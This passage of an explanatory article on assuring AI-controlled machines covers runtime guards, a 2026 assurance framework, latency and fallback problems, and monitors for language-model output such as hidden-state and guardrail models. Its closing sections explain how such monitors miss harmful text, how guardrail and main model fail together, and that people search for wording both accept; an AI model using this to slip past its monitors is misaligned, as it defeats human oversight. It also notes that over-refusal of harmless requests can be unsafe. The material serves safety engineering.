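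The paper also tests filters on a visuomotor policy, a learned controller that turns camera images into movements much as a vision-language-action model does. One version of the filter judges a command by using a second network to predict what the camera will show next. This network has only 19 million parameters, but it was too slow to compare 50 or more possible commands on a large graphics processor. A version that skips the prediction compared thousands in 10 milliseconds. This matters because even with three choices per joint, a robot with seven joints has 2,187 possible commands.

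Size therefore does affect guarding when the guard contains a learned model, but only the guard's own size matters. A learned filter also loses the main advantage of the 42-metre rule, which is that engineers can read and prove it. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, a robot with such a filter is not "assuredly guarded".

### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

The most complete current proposal for putting these pieces together came out of the expert meeting of March 2026, a four-day seminar at the Shonan Village Center in Japan. In October 2026, 14 of its 23 participants published the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. In it, Zheng and colleagues divide the work into three "pillars" and a layer that operates while the machine runs:

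- **Architecture.** Foundation models help to build a symbolic world model, an explicit list of objects, positions and relations. They do not control the machine directly.
- **Testing.** Engineers compare the machine's behaviour with its specification, look for failures, and use the results to set the monitors' thresholds.
- **Verification.** Engineers prove properties of the parts that have a precise specification, including the interfaces between neural networks and conventional software. They derive monitors and safety constraints from these proofs.
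- **Runtime assurance.** A Simplex arrangement lets the learned controller act only while the monitored conditions hold.

In the braking car, for example, a vision-language model might report "pedestrian, 46 metres ahead, error up to 2 metres". The pedestrian is at least 44 metres away, so the 42-metre rule lets the car continue. If tests show that the error can reach 5 metres in rain, the pedestrian could be only 41 metres away, so the guard brakes. The architecture ensures that the report includes an error bound, testing provides the 5-metre bound, and verification provides the 42-metre rule.

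This arrangement could also make updates easier. If a new vision model meets the same error requirement, engineers don't have to repeat the proof about braking. They do have to test the new model against that requirement, since no proof shows that the model meets it.

Several of the components exist. Researchers have verified a simulated emergency brake together with its neural controller, and have used language models to turn traffic rules and accident reports into tests. NeuroSymLand converts a drone's camera images into statements with probabilities and uses them to assess which landing sites are safe. The seminar report by Zheng and colleagues describes it as safer and easier to interpret than the best purely neural methods.

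Nobody has demonstrated the whole stack on one machine. Zheng and colleagues present the remaining work as an agenda with four open problems: writing specifications, keeping the world model faithful to reality, combining different kinds of evidence, and keeping the safety case valid after updates. They want to start with tasks whose results a computer can check, then assure whole systems made of such parts, and leave direct proofs about general-purpose models for last. They ask how much of a system has a specification that someone can check and enforce, and reject the question "how large a foundation model can we verify?"

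That is a sensible response to the size problem, but it depends on the world model being right. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that if the model leaves out a pedestrian, the later reasoning can be formally correct about a world that doesn't match the real one. Guards already had this problem with their own perception before anyone connected them to a language model. The stack at least gives engineers a specific place to look for the error.

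The first pillar also conflicts with the way robotics is developing. A vision-language-action model maps images directly to movements, so it may never produce a list of objects. Engineers can still treat it as the untrusted controller in a Simplex arrangement, but the guard then needs a separate source of information about the surroundings.

### A correct movement with the wrong object

A geometric filter can't detect whether a movement makes sense. A kitchen robot that brings someone a glass of bleach instead of water may keep a safe distance from every person and obstacle. It would move in almost the same way with a glass of water, so no limit on speed or distance could distinguish the two.

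Some researchers extend the filter to such cases. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions earlier work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions for "semantic safety constraints", which depend on what the objects are. One such rule might keep a full cup away from a laptop. Once the robot has located both, applying the rule is ordinary geometry. But the system must also recognise the objects and take into account that water damages laptops, and engineers would probably use another large model for this. The proof then covers the distance between the two objects, and testing still has to show that the system picked the right ones.

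Engineers can avoid some of these errors by changing the surroundings, for example by locking the bleach away or requiring a barcode scan before a hospital robot hands over a medicine. A barcode reader is a good guard because its job has a precise specification, but it relies on the bottle being labelled correctly.

### A one-second answer at 20 metres a second

Du and Chan report that language models generally take seconds to minutes to make a decision, while control loops run in milliseconds. A car moving at 72 km/h travels 20 metres during a one-second delay.

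A slow model doesn't weaken a guard that works without it. If an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead and the model takes a second to suggest a lane change, the car is by then 40 metres from the obstacle and the guard has already started to brake. The passengers are safe, but the model's suggestion came too late to help.

If the guard itself has to wait for a large model, the delay becomes a safety problem. Suppose it starts a new check as soon as it has finished the last one. An obstacle may come within range just after a check has begun, so the car can travel for two full checks before it reacts. It also needs 40 metres to stop:

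| Time for each answer | Distance covered in that time | Distance at which the guard must brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 1 m | 42 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 2 m | 44 m |
| 1 second | 20 m | 80 m |
| 10 seconds | 200 m | 440 m |

A model with more parameters usually takes longer to answer on the same hardware. Du and Chan describe attempts to shorten the delay with smaller models, and with designs that leave slow reasoning to a data centre and keep urgent decisions on board. Vision-language-action models can already act in less than a second. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters in slow processes such as greenhouse climate control, where researchers have tried GPT-4o as a direct controller.

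### Machines that cannot simply stop

A guard also needs something safe to do when it takes over. A factory robot arm can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a car that stops in the fast lane may cause an accident. Switching off an insulin pump is also dangerous, because the user's blood sugar will rise.

Zheng and colleagues suggest restricted speed, hovering or an aborted mission as alternatives to an emergency stop, depending on the machine. Each works only in some states. A drone 3 kilometres from home, flying at 10 metres a second, needs five minutes to return, so its guard has to turn it round while it still has more than five minutes of charge. If the guard waits until the battery is nearly empty, it can only land the drone on whatever is below.

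The size of the main model does not affect when the guard has to take over. But with a more capable model, owners may be tempted to use the machine where no safe fallback exists, such as on a long flight over a city.

### Monitors for text

Text has no position or speed, so nobody can calculate how far a sentence is from causing harm. When a model's text triggers an action in a computer system, engineers can still add a guard that checks the action before it happens. For example, a payment program can refuse to send money until a person approves it, whatever the model writes. Ferrando's *Watchdogs and Oracles* proposes this kind of runtime verification as a guardrail for autonomous systems that use language models, but presents it as a vision for future research. When a chatbot gives advice directly to a person, no later step can block the advice, so the monitor has to judge the text itself.

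One type of monitor uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally for each token. At the Shonan seminar, Lei Ma of the University of Tokyo and the University of Alberta presented a framework of this type called LUNA. It works roughly as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Record the hidden states for many responses. Each might be a list of 5,000 numbers.
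2. Compress each list to three numbers, and divide the range of each into ten parts. This gives 1,000 cells, and every response becomes a path from cell to cell.
3. Count how often each cell follows each other cell. The result is a Markov chain, a much simpler model of the language model's behaviour.
4. Use responses that people have already judged to give the cells a meaning. Perhaps 90 per cent of the answers that passed through one cell were true, but only 20 per cent of those that passed through another.

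The monitor can then raise an alarm when a new response follows an unusual path or passes through many cells linked to false answers. The monitor adds almost no computation. For each token, compressing 5,000 numbers to three takes about 15,000 multiplications, while Mistral Large 4 performs around 100 billion operations.

The seminar report presents LUNA as a proof of concept and gives no detection rates. The monitor that checked internal values in the runway network missed four out of five errors, which is some reason for caution. LUNA also merges all the states in a cell, so it can't separate a true answer from a false one if both follow the same path. A carmaker that uses a model over the internet usually can't see the hidden states, and the old cells may no longer mean the same thing after a model update.

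Another method from the seminar needs only the model's confidence at each step of its reasoning. Ivan Ruchkin of the University of Florida uses signal temporal logic to find patterns that distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. Such a pattern might be "confidence stays above 0.6 throughout the second half". The patterns carried over from one task to another, but the best numbers in them varied from question to question. His estimates were better calibrated than those of existing methods, so answers with 80 per cent confidence were closer to being right 80 per cent of the time. That helps a user decide when to check an answer, but even with perfect calibration, one in five of those answers would be wrong.

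### When the monitor is a large model too

The other common type of monitor reads the finished text. It is often a second language model, called a guardrail model, that labels each request or response as acceptable or harmful. A guardrail with a billion parameters adds about 2 per cent to the computation of Mistral Large 4, and one as large as the main model doubles it.

The delay a guardrail adds can be a bigger problem than the computation it uses. If the main model writes 50 tokens a second and the guardrail waits for a complete response of 1,000 tokens, the user waits 20 seconds before seeing a word. The guardrail could check every 50 tokens instead, but then the user may already have read the first half of a dangerous recipe before the guardrail flags it.

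Participants at the seminar considered small guardrail models a realistic target for formal proof. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University suggested starting with small, fully open language models such as SmolLM2-135M, since verifiers can already analyse networks with around 100 million parameters. That comparison is too optimistic, because the competition's network of that size was an image network without attention, and verifiers still struggle with far smaller transformers. A proof would also need a definition of harmful text, which nobody has for general conversation. A more plausible starting point is a guardrail with a narrower job, such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot.

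Without a proof, the protection depends on how often the guardrail and the main model fail together. As with two perception systems in a car, their failures may not be independent, because the two models may have learned from similar data. Suppose the guardrail misses 1 in 100 harmful texts in general, but half of those the main model writes. If the main model writes something harmful once in 10,000 responses, one harmful text gets through every 20,000 responses instead of every million. People who want harmful output will also look for wording that both models accept, so results on ordinary text are likely to overstate the protection.

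Lowering the guardrail's threshold would catch more harmful texts, but when harm is rare, most of the extra alarms would be false. The system would then refuse more harmless requests, and a refusal can be unsafe, for instance when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

To support a claimed miss rate of at most 1 per cent by the 3/n rule, the guardrail would have to catch all of 300 harmful texts that the main model wrote in real use. A developer with a fairly safe model has few such texts, and texts that people or other models write for the test may be easier to catch.
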